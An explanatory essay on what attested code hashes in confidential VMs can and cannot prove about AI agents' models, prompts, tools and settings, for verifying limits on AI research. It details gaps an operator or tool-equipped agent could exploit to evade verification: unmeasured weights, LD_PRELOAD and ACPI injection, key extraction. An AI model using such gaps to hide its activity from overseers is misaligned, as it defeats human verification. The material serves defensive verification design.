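# What an attested code hash cannot reveal about an AI agent's inputs and behavior

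## How an attested code hash is made and what it certifies

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone at a distance which software it has loaded. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software, puts it into a report, and signs the report with a key that only genuine hardware of that make should hold. Cloud customers use attestation to check a rented machine before they send it anything private. People who work on AI governance have also proposed using it to verify agreements by states or companies not to do certain kinds of AI research. The party that runs the computers (the operator) could send attestation reports to the party that judges compliance (the verifier), who would then not need to see anybody's trade secrets or user data.

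Most attested software is general-purpose. An inference server, the program that loads a language model and answers prompts with it, will run whichever model it is given. A training framework will train on whatever data it is given. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a web browser, and nearly everything it does depends on its model, its instructions and what it reads as it works. The same code hash can therefore match both permitted and prohibited work.

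### Digests and protected machines

The fingerprint is a digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which accepts input of any size. SHA-384, the function that matters most here, returns 48 bytes. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover an input from its digest or to find two inputs with the same digest. Anyone who has a file can therefore hash it to check whether it matches a given digest. Without the file, they can do little except guess at files and test each guess.

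An ordinary computer can hash its own software, but a dishonest operator can make it send any digest. Hardware makers address this with the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine whose contents the operator can neither read nor change, if the hardware works as claimed. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), the processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that no software can reach and keeps a tamper-evident record of what has loaded. It also signs with keys that trace back to a secret key fused into the chip at the factory. Debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside the area, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on serving models from TEEs.

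Intel's early TEEs each held one specially written application. AI work needs the newer kind, the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which is a whole virtual computer with its own operating system inside a TEE. The hypervisor, the operator's program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, can normally read everything in a virtual machine. It still allocates memory and processor time to a CVM, but it can read only ciphertext. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Ordinary software, including inference servers, runs in a CVM with little or no modification. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working example in which the open-source server vLLM runs the Llama-3 8B model in a TDX virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU attached over an encrypted link.

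### Measured boot, stage by stage

A CVM starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the digest before handing over control. A tampered kernel could record false digests for the programs it loads, but the firmware will already have recorded the tampered kernel's own digest. The chain starts with the processor, which measures the first stage.

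On an Intel machine the first stage is a virtual firmware, which the operator's hypervisor copies into the new machine's memory page by page. Intel's specification sets out what happens meanwhile. For each page, the TDX module (Intel's own software, running in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter) folds the page's address into a running SHA-384 digest. A further call folds in the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. When the hypervisor declares the build finished, the module closes the digest, and any later attempt to add to it fails. The result is the launch measurement, which Intel calls MRTD and which most people mean by "the code hash". Since the hypervisor does the copying but not the hashing, it can load the wrong firmware only by producing the wrong digest. (It may skip hashing the contents of a page that the new machine will wipe anyway, in which case the digest covers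 only the page's address.)

AMD's chips do nearly the same thing on a separate security processor. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the documentation of a product that runs containers in CVMs, explains that for each new page, the processor hashes the old digest together with the page and its metadata.

The firmware then hashes the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, the kernel's command line, and a small initial file system holding the first programs the kernel runs. The command line is a string of options that can point the kernel at a different disk or switch off a protection. The root file system, which holds all the libraries and tools, can be many gigabytes, so a common design hashes it in blocks ahead of time and puts a single digest of all the blocks on the command line. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it. Finally, the application is either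 part of the root file system, which the chain already covers, or a container with its own digest.

Products differ in where they put these digests. Enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains that in a TDX machine under Linux's KVM hypervisor, the firmware's digest goes into MRTD, and digests of software that loads afterwards can go into separate runtime registers. AMD's report has no such registers. Secret Network, which rents out CVMs, hashes the firmware, kernel, command line, both file systems and the application's configuration file consecutively into the single launch measurement. Edgeless Systems' launch measurement covers the kernel, the initial file system and the command line, and a digest of the container policy goes into another field. Two operators can therefore each publish a "code hash" for the same inference server that covers quite different amounts of software, so a verifier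 has to find out what each hash includes.

### The extend rule

A runtime register is a 48-byte slot that software inside the CVM can add to but cannot overwrite. Intel provides four of them. All four start at zero, and the only way to write to one is to *extend* it:

`new = H(old || H(x))`

Here x is the item to record, H is SHA-384, and `||` joins two strings end to end. (On Intel's hardware the software computes the inner hash and the TDX module the outer one.) Suppose the firmware records a kernel K and then a command line C:

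`R1 = H(0 || H(K))`
`R2 = H(R1 || H(C))`

Recording C before K would give `H(H(0 || H(C)) || H(K))`. The last hash has a different input, so the register's final value is different. A single 48-byte value therefore identifies a whole sequence of any length, including its order.

The operator also has no feasible way to disguise what has already booted. Suppose the operator has booted a forbidden kernel K′ and wants the register to hold R1, the value K would have produced. The register now holds R1′ = `H(0 || H(K′))`, and the operator can only extend it further. That would require a value v for which `H(R1′ || v)` equals R1, and finding one takes about 2³⁸⁴ guesses with a sound 384-bit hash. The rule comes from the Trusted Platform Module, an older security chip. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that extending that chip's registers is a one-way operation,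 so nobody can remove a measurement. Restarting clears the register, but the machine must then boot again, and the new record starts with whatever it boots.

The verifier cannot recover the list of items from a register, so the operator sends an event log with it, listing each item and its digest. The verifier starts from zero, folds in the entries in order and compares the result with the signed register. The log needs no separate protection, because an altered log no longer produces the register's value. Measurement can continue long after boot. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the Integrity Measurement Architecture, a Linux subsystem that hashes files as programs access them and extends a register with each entry. Somebody has to write the policy that determines which files it hashes.

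The extend rule protects whatever software has recorded, but it does not require software to record anything. If a program loads a file without extending a register, the register stays unchanged.

### Reading and checking a report

When software inside the CVM requests a report, the hardware gathers the launch measurement, the runtime registers if it has any, its firmware version numbers, and some flags and labels that the hypervisor set at launch. It also includes a 64-byte field called the report data, which the requesting software can fill with any content and the hardware copies without interpreting. In AMD's format, the launch measurement takes up 48 of the report's 1,184 bytes, according to the constants in Debian's *abi.go*. The request passes through the hypervisor, but under AMD's firmware specification the CVM and the security processor share a key, so the hypervisor cannot read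 the request or alter it undetected.

The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and requires it in the report data field so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. Edgeless Systems' product fills this field with a digest of both the nonce and the public key that the CVM uses for encrypted connections. Including the key prevents the operator from passing the nonce to a machine running the expected code, collecting a valid report, and then using a different machine to communicate with the verifier.

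An AMD chip then signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip and its firmware version numbers, so a chip on old firmware signs with a different key. A chain of certificates connects that key to AMD's root key. An Intel processor first authenticates the report with a key that only that processor can use. A small program on the same machine, called the quoting enclave, then checks the result and signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.

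A careful verifier goes through a report in roughly this order:

1. Check the signature, then each certificate up to the vendor's root, and make sure that the vendor has not revoked any of them.
2. Compare the firmware versions with the list of known vulnerabilities. A patch makes every machine still on the old version suspect from that day.
3. Look at the flags. On Intel's hardware the hypervisor can read and write the memory of a machine launched in debug mode, which defeats the whole purpose.
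4. Recompute the report data from the nonce and the connection key.
5. Compare the launch measurement with the reference value, the digest that the verifier expects.
6. Replay the event log against the runtime registers, and look up a reference value for every entry.

Steps 5 and 6 are only as reliable as the reference values. The verifier can compute the expected digest independently if the binary is published, or if the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles it gets the same bytes. Otherwise the verifier has to take the digest from the software's supplier, and then, as Imamura points out, a match confirms only that something with this digest is running. Sadeghi and Stüble objected as early as 2004 that a digest is only an identifier. This situation is common. *OpenPcc* surveyed the private inference designs of several large companies and found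 that Apple publishes its server images but only part of the source and build process, while Google and Anthropic publish neither binaries nor source. A verifier under a research agreement might be able to negotiate better access than the public gets, and probably should.

If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that a genuine processor with known firmware started a virtual machine from known bytes, and that the machine then loaded the software listed in the log. The verifier also knows that something inside that machine handled the nonce after the verifier chose it. The checks do not cover settings the software loaded after launch, or other virtual machines the operator may be running on the same host.

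### Whether to believe the hardware

The rest of the argument assumes that the attestation report is genuine, but recent attacks have made that assumption less safe. In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and reads the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign any report they like. The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory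 Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. The forum post reports the same position from Intel and adds that a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption. A cloud customer can perhaps accept this risk because the provider physically secures its servers, but under a research agreement the operator is the suspect and controls access to the servers. The vendors' root keys create a separate risk, since anyone able to certify a new attestation key can produce valid reports for arbitrary measurements without having a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept, which seems right, especially where the vendor's home country is a party to the agreement. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several keys and parties, which would help against one dishonest vendor but much less against an operator who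 can open the server.

### One image, two models

Suppose the hardware is sound and nobody has stolen a key. An operator builds one disk image containing vLLM and starts it twice, on TDX machines with identical virtual hardware and firmware. The first time, vLLM loads model A, a chat model that the agreement allows. The second time, it loads model B, which the agreement forbids. Both times, the weights (the billions of numbers, produced by training, that distinguish one model from another) come from a storage server after the CVM has started. Nobody has arranged to record anything extra. In the table, identical symbols stand for equal values.

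| Field in Intel's report | What it holds here | Run with model A | Run with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | Processor firmware and TDX module | v | v |
| ATTRIBUTES | Flags, including debug mode | debug off | debug off |
| MRTD | Launch measurement of the virtual firmware | m | m |
| RTMR0 to RTMR2 | Boot settings, kernel, command line, initial file system | r₀, r₁, r₂ | r₀, r₁, r₂ |
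| RTMR3 | Nothing recorded | 0 | 0 |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Optional labels, left empty | 0 | 0 |
| REPORTDATA | Digest of nonce and connection key | d₁ | d₂ |
| Signature | Covers all of the above | s₁ | s₂ |

The last two rows differ only because each run has its own nonce and connection key. Two runs of model A would differ in the same way. Everything that describes software is identical, so a verifier holding both reports cannot tell which one belongs to the forbidden model. Evidence from the GPU would not help, because the H100's attestation measures the GPU's firmware.

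Timing explains part of this. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, load after the TDX module has finalized the launch digest, MRTD. The hypervisor adds memory to the running machine through a different call from the one it used during the build, and the processor encrypts pages added this way but doesn't hash them into MRTD. Another field, MROWNERCONFIG, is empty but could have held a digest of the weights. The Linux kernel documentation describes it as an identifier for configuration "specific to the workload rather than the run-time or OS". The hardware stores whatever value it receives at launch, including zero.

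Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and count both the model's weights and the user's input as *parameters* of that computation. vLLM treats both as numbers to multiply. For any model of a supported design, it reads a file that describes the model's layout, loads the matching weights and runs them on whatever text comes in. Swapping one model for another doesn't change the program, just as opening a different document doesn't change a word processor. A new prompt doesn't change it either, so a request for a dinner recipe and a request to design a forbidden training experiment pass through the same measured instructions.

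The hash does certify any behavior of the code that doesn't depend on its inputs. If the measured server logs every request, it logs requests to model B too, and a verifier who has read the source can rely on this as long as the software keeps running as it was loaded. But what the server computes for each request depends on unmeasured inputs, which affect its behavior but don't appear in the attested evidence. Here these include the model and everything sent to it.

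## Turning a research restriction into a claim that evidence can test

How much the unmeasured inputs matter depends on the rule the verifier has to check. If an agreement specified only which inference server an operator may run, the code hash would be enough. But the rules people have proposed for AI research concern models, training, experiments and computing power.

### What the proposals would forbid or cap

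*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, is the fullest draft. It sets out, article by article, a treaty led by the United States and China. Its thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. States would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains a finished model. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to show officials all the training code and data, keep to a whitelist of techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Officials could also ask for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save as training proceeds.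 Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The treaty defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A separate article restricts research, at any scale, into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A technical body would classify this research as either banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

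This article can't rely on a compute threshold, because useful experiments are often small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed its drafters assume, those 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but would finish a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in about 18 hours.

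Scher leaves open which research to ban and catalogs 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban. Many of them depend on people, such as whistleblowers and resident auditors. Five apply to AI chips that the operator has declared, and attested records could help with all five:

- reviewing training code for new methods
- reviewing training data for prohibited improvements
- scanning prompts and outputs for restricted research
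- classifying what the chips are doing, to catch experiments
- restricting the chips to approved models

Scher also suggests having an AI screen all the code at high-risk organizations. One difficulty is proving to outsiders that the right review happened every time, and attestation might help with that too.

The 2026 proposals to slow down automated AI research focus more on compute. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing that research. IFP, a US think tank, considers the word "pacing" vague and would start by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes an option that would have each company spend at least 70% of its compute on outside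 users and 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and outputs of the safety work. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, and requiring them to log every workload so that an auditor can check that share. In a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that caps and age limits on models are about equally good, and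 they would combine the two if politics allowed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A company could therefore make a model much better at research without changing its pretraining loss.

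*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Evaluators with that much access could probably read the prompts themselves. Attested records matter more where an operator refuses such access. Scher and colleagues expect this problem at military and intelligence data centers, and would accept fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks there.

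### Four claims

A verifier can't compare a digest with "research that would materially advance toward superintelligence". The proposals reduce, without too much loss, to four claims about a given set of machines over a given period:

1. Only approved models ran. Scher's restriction of chips to approved models has this form, and so does the nine-month rule. A limit on pretraining loss would become a condition for approval.
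2. No training took place. Where an agreement allows some training, the claim becomes that every run stayed under the FLOP threshold and used permitted code and data.
3. No agent carried out prohibited experiments. This has to include designing an experiment and writing its code, since the agent's operator can run the code somewhere else.
4. Research compute stayed under a cap.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists similar claims that attestation might one day support, for example, that a developer left a prohibited dataset out of training. It concludes that the technology still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

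The claim about experiments is the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In 2025 they added that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but a year later Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successor was the main reason for a drastic speedup.

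Two of the other claims have the same difficulty. Under the nine-month rule, a new model may serve customers but may not do AI research, so the verifier must know what the model was doing as well as which model ran. Under a compute cap, someone must separate research from other work before adding up the hours, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. All four claims also fail if the operator has machines that the verifier doesn't know about, which is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants audited accounts of compute to support nearly every kind of limit.

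### Activity as a function of its inputs

What a machine does can be written as a function:

`activity = F(code, settings, weights, prompts, data, tools, replies)`

Settings include options such as how long a model may reason before it answers. Data means training sets and any files the software reads. Replies are anything the software receives from outside while it runs, such as web pages, search results and messages from other agents. Settings and tools should be listed separately because they can change what an approved model can do. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an agent's capability comes from the surrounding software as much as from the model, and a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer.

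An attested code hash fixes the first argument of F. (It also fixes a few settings, such as the kernel's command line.) If c is the measured code, the hash alone supports a claim only when

`F(c, s, w, p, d, t, r)` is permitted for every possible `s, w, p, d, t, r`

An attested code hash can support the claim that a measured server logs every request, provided that no setting can turn the log off. On an ordinary inference server, it can't support the claim that only approved models ran, because the reports for models A and B were identical.

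The claim "No training took place" is harder to judge. If the measured image contains no code that can change a model's weights, and the model has no tool that runs programs, then no prompt can make the server train anything, and the claim seems to follow from the hash. With such a tool, however, a prompt can lead the model to write a training script and start it. The script is new code that entered the machine as data after the measurement, and under F it is one more consequence of p and t.

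Even without such a tool, the server may be contributing to training that happens elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and a training program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. The attempts are ordinary inference and can run on a separate machine. Dean and Larsen classify them as internal inference, alongside evaluations and the company's own coding agents, and propose that each inference log record whether the output feeds into training. An operator could therefore truthfully claim that no training took place on a machine, even if it spent the whole month generating attempts for a training run.

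### Measure, commit or constrain

There are three ways to deal with an input that the code hash leaves open.

Software that the hardware has already measured can *measure* an input by hashing it before use and recording the digest in the attested evidence. The verifier then checks whether the digest matches a reference value. In Imamura's design for a private model behind an open-source server, the server hashes the weights it has loaded and puts the digest into the report data, a runtime register or the event log. The verifier can trust the digest because the server's source code is public and its own measurement matches. An allowed model and a forbidden one then produce different reports. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest in every later attestation, which avoids rereading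 gigabytes for each request. Measurement suits inputs that have few versions, because somebody has to supply a reference value for each.

To *commit* to the input, the operator publishes its digest now and keeps the data in case the verifier later demands to see it. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* fixes a user's private inputs this way before the computation begins, and a final attestation ties the inputs, the model and the system prompt to the output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for a whole data center. The verifier hashes and timestamps all the traffic going in and out, and the operator must later show, on request, that the declared workloads correspond to it. Commitment uses the same hashing as measurement, but the verifier has no reference value and learns nothing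 about the content until the operator opens the commitment. The operator can't, however, swap in a more innocent version afterwards. An agreement that relies on commitments should treat lost data as a violation, because otherwise an operator could destroy incriminating data and blame a disk failure.

Measured code can *constrain* an input by rejecting any value outside a limit. For example, a server can carry a list of approved weight digests and shut down if the file it loads isn't among them. The verifier reads that check once in the source code, and the code hash covers it from then on. The verifier doesn't need to know which approved model ran. This method works only if a program can determine whether a value is within the limit. A program can easily check whether a digest is on a list, but it needs a classifier to detect whether a prompt asks for prohibited research, and Scher warns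 that users or models could disguise the work to get past one. Scher also names digital rights management, which has a poor track record, as the closest precedent for chips that run only approved models.

A measured input to the function has one possible value, which the verifier knows. A committed input also has one possible value, but the verifier doesn't know it yet. A constrained input can still take many values, and the claim holds if all of them are harmless.

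### The substitution test

A verifier can look for holes in a proposed record before anyone builds it. Start with one of the four claims and a list of the evidence that the operator would send. Then go through the inputs one at a time:

1. Replace the input with another value that the operator could supply.
2. Ask whether the evidence would change, leaving aside nonces and keys that differ every time anyway.
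3. Ask whether the activity could now be prohibited.

If replacing an input could make the activity prohibited without changing the evidence, the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the evidence would change, the verifier must still be able to tell a good value from a bad one, either by comparing it with a reference value or by opening a commitment, because a different digest alone doesn't show whether the new input is acceptable. If no replacement could make the activity prohibited, there is no reason to record the input for that claim. Leaving it out saves work and protects the operator's secrets.

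Changing one input at a time can miss violations that require a combination of two. A request for a training experiment may do little harm if the agent cannot run programs, and a tool for running programs does little harm if users only ask for invoices. Testers can catch these violations by setting the other inputs to the most dangerous values the evidence permits before substituting the one under test.

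### One coding agent on two days

Suppose an operator sells access to a coding agent. One measured image contains vLLM and the agent program, which lets the model run shell commands, install packages and read the web. The server hashes the model's weights at startup, and the digest is on the verifier's approved list. On Monday a customer asks the agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. On Tuesday the operator's own researchers take over the same machines for research that the agreement bans. They ask the agent for twelve variations on an optimizer, the part of a training program that calculates how to adjust the weights, along with code that tests each variation on a small model and a ranking of the results.

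Monday's and Tuesday's reports match in the weight digest and in every field that describes software. Replacing the prompt turned permitted work into prohibited work without changing the evidence, so the claim about experiments fails.

The digest is better evidence for the claim about approved models, because different weights in the server would change it. But the agent has a shell and an internet connection, so it could download a second model and run it beside the first, and the server would never hash it. The shell also undermines the claim that no training took place, because the agent can run the test script it has just written, and no register contains that script's digest.

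The operator could prevent some of this by restricting the agent's tools. If the measured code confines the shell to a sandbox without a GPU or network access, the agent can't fetch another model or train one of any significant size. Tuesday's researchers would still get their twelve optimizers and the test code, and going by Barnett's estimate, they might need only eight H100s elsewhere to run the tests.

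Whether a coding agent's compute counts toward the cap depends on who uses the agent and for what. Dean and Larsen count customers' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as serving customers, and a company's use of its own coding agents as internal inference, which falls under capabilities research when it helps improve AI. So only the researchers' hours on Tuesday count toward the cap, not the customers' hours on Monday, although the chips, the model and the number of hours may be identical. The proposed log would record the user's key, the model and the number of tokens for each workload, and for internal use any AI research jobs that the agent launched. These records would distinguish the two days as long as the researchers use their own keys. If they sign in through a customer account instead, their work would be identifiable from the transcript, but the log omits transcripts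 for customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain data.

Measuring the prompts wouldn't help, because nobody can supply a reference value in advance for what a user will type. For a service like this one, the workable approach is probably to measure the weights, constrain the tools, and commit to the full record of prompts, replies and commands so that the verifier can open a sample.

### Where each input enters

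The table below covers the inputs most likely to matter in serving or training a model. It assumes the usual arrangement, with programs on the measured disk image and models and data on separate storage. The third column defines the launch measurement broadly, to include whatever the boot chain records in runtime registers. An operator could move many of these inputs into the image, but every change to them would then require a rebuilt image and a new reference value for the verifier.

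| Input | Where it enters | Does the launch measurement normally cover it? | Violation it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch arguments | Options for the server or training program at startup | Kernel options, yes; the program's own options, only if they are in the image | Turning off a log, or loading a different model |
| Weights | Files that the server reads from storage after boot | No | Running a forbidden model |
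| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that modify a model, sometimes for a single request | No | Running a fine-tuned model under an approved model's name |
| Tokenizer | File that determines how text splits into the units a model reads | No; it usually sits beside the weights | Using an unapproved training method, or slipping text past a filter that splits it differently |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, from a configuration file or sent with each request | Only if it is in the image | Turning a customer-service model into a research agent |
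| Retrieved documents | Files and search results that an agent reads while working | No | Supplying an experiment plan that the user's prompt leaves out |
| Tools | Programs and outside services that an agent can call | Programs in the image, yes; outside services, no | Starting a training job on another machine |
| Datasets | Files that the training program reads as it runs | No | Training on prohibited data, such as another model's output |
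| Reward code | Program that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, often supplied with the task | Only if it is in the image | Training a model to do AI research under the label of a permitted skill |
| Hyperparameters | Numbers such as model size, learning rate and step count, usually from a configuration file | Only if the file is in the image | Exceeding a FLOP threshold |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights that a training run starts from or writes out | No | Splitting one banned run into several small ones |

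## Covering start-up settings that are loaded after the measurement

Start-up settings are probably the easiest of the inputs in the table above to change. For example, turning off a log can take a one-word edit to a text file. A program gets its settings from command-line arguments, configuration files and environment variables (named values it inherits when it starts). In many deployments, some or all of these arrive after the hardware has finished the launch measurement.

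Operators leave settings out of the image so they can use it for many jobs. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describe CVM images as generic and policies as specific to each workload. Red Hat, which sells software for running containers in CVMs, supplies workload-specific data when the machine starts so customers don't have to build a custom image each time. Some settings also differ between machines doing the same job. If the image contained each machine's network address and certificates, a verifier checking a thousand machines would need a thousand reference values.

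### The WhatsApp review

Unmeasured settings caused serious problems in WhatsApp's private AI service. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, can't read them. Its Private Processing feature sends a batch of messages to a language model to summarize. Meta runs the model in CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, so that its own engineers can't read the messages there either. The app checks an attestation report before it sends anything.

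Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the service before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. In February 2025, six consultants spent a combined two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to deployed machines, and they started the images with modified hypervisors and data disks. They assumed that the attacker was a Meta insider with physical access to the servers, which is close to the position of an operator under a research agreement. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

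The consultants found 28 issues: eight high-severity, four medium-severity, four low-severity and 12 informational. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 and partly addressed four. The eight it did not address were all low-severity or informational. Meta fully resolved six of the high-severity issues and partly addressed the other two: the service couldn't fully prove that a processor was one of Meta's own, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the images from source.

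### Settings that brought in new code

Each virtual machine received a data disk from its host that held the machine's network address, certificates and other files. One file set environment variables for a helper service that started before the main server. On Linux, the environment variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library before its own. An insider could have put a malicious library on the disk and set LD_PRELOAD in that file so that the helper service loaded it. The library would have run with full administrator rights and could have replaced the main server with a copy that leaked users' messages.

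The attestation would still have passed. NCC Group, another security firm, reviewed the service in the same months. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the launch check covered the firmware, kernel, initial file system and command line. The kernel also verified the root file system. The attack changed none of these, because the measured software read an unmeasured file and applied the settings in it. This is worse than an operator changing an ordinary option, because the code hash no longer determines even which code is running.

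Meta fixed the problem by accepting only a predefined set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta stop passing any outside data through environment variables in the long term.

Another high-severity finding concerned ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs that the kernel runs as it sets up each device, so a malicious hypervisor could describe a fake device whose program reads or overwrites the virtual machine's memory. The consultants tested this with a fake device whose program wrote a marker value to an address they had chosen, and they then found the value there from inside the virtual machine. AMD's processor doesn't hash the tables at launch,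 so the launch measurement stayed the same.

Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that compares the ACPI tables it receives with an expected digest, which the launch measurement now includes. Intel machines can use a runtime register instead. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the firmware settings measured into the first register on its TDX machines include ACPI.

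The NCC Group reviewers found a related problem, which Meta also fixed. The hypervisor could have attached extra network interfaces to the virtual machine, and private data could have left through them. An agreement that relies on an agent having no network access would also need to rule out such interfaces.

Two other high-severity findings concerned how the app checked reports. The reports contained no nonce, so an attacker who extracted a machine's key once could have reused its report indefinitely, from any computer. Meta added a random value from each connection. The app also took the firmware's patch level from the report, so compromised firmware could have supplied any number. The app now checks that number against the certificate AMD issued for the chip's key, and a verifier under an agreement should do the same.

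### Four ways to cover a setting

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* advises developers to measure every piece of data a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Developers can include settings in the attested evidence in several ways.

One way to cover these settings is to put a digest of the configuration file on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a service that does this for AI models running in CVMs. A single file lists the container images, the digest of the model, the version of the CVM image and the resources to allocate. When the machine starts, a measured boot program hashes the file on disk and compares the result with the digest on the command line. An operator who changes the file has to change the digest too for the two to match, and then the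 launch measurement no longer matches its reference value. Tinfoil publishes the file, so anyone can see which settings the digest represents.

The verifier also has to read the code that makes the comparison. Hess and colleagues imagine an insider who modifies the firmware to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The firmware would behave normally in ordinary tests, but an attacker could find a malicious file that passes the comparison with only about four billion guesses.

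A digest of a configuration file fixes its text, but the text may refer to something that can change. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) examines a system that runs containers in TDX machines and extends a runtime register with the digest of the main configuration file. That file could name a container image by a tag such as `latest`. Anyone with write access to the image store could put different software behind the tag, and the machine would download and run it while the digest stayed the same. The file also listed the names of environment variables the host could supply, but not their values, so the host could change them. The register did not cover two other configuration files. The developers agreed to tell customers that production systems must name images by digest, but a verifier should still check the file for tags.

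Another option is to put a policy's digest in a report field that the hypervisor fills at launch (HOST_DATA on AMD, MRCONFIGID on Intel). The policy specifies which containers may run and with which settings. A policy engine inside the measured image hashes the policy it receives, compares the hash with the field, and then checks the host's commands against the policy. The FOSDEM slides suggest fixing the image digests, allowing some variation in environment variables, and rejecting the host's commands by default. Imamura has the verifier compare the launch measurement with the expected engine's measurement, the field with the expected policy's digest, and the container digest inside the policy with its reference value.

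The policy may allow more than the verifier assumes. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use the permissive default policy in production and tells them to at least disable the request that lets an administrator run commands inside a container. Edgeless Systems says that, despite its own policy check, the host can leave out a container, start containers in any order, or drop an environment variable that was present when the policy was generated. If a separate container writes the audit log, the operator could leave that container out.

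The Linux file measurement log records files without blocking any. Each entry gives a file's path and digest, and Imamura explains that the verifier can allow or forbid particular combinations of the two, for example to forbid every version of a library with a known vulnerability. If an operator starts the server with a different configuration file and the logging policy covers that file, the log will contain an entry that can't be removed. But the server still starts, and the verifier learns of the change only by reading the log. The log also doesn't record arguments or environment variables unless they come from a logged file.

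AMD's processors have no runtime registers, so on AMD machines the log needs a virtual Trusted Platform Module, and the verifier has to know who controls that module. Imamura describes one that runs inside the CVM, isolated from both the guest operating system and the hypervisor. On Google Cloud's AMD machines, according to Google Cloud, software rather than AMD's hardware attests to the virtual module's measurements.

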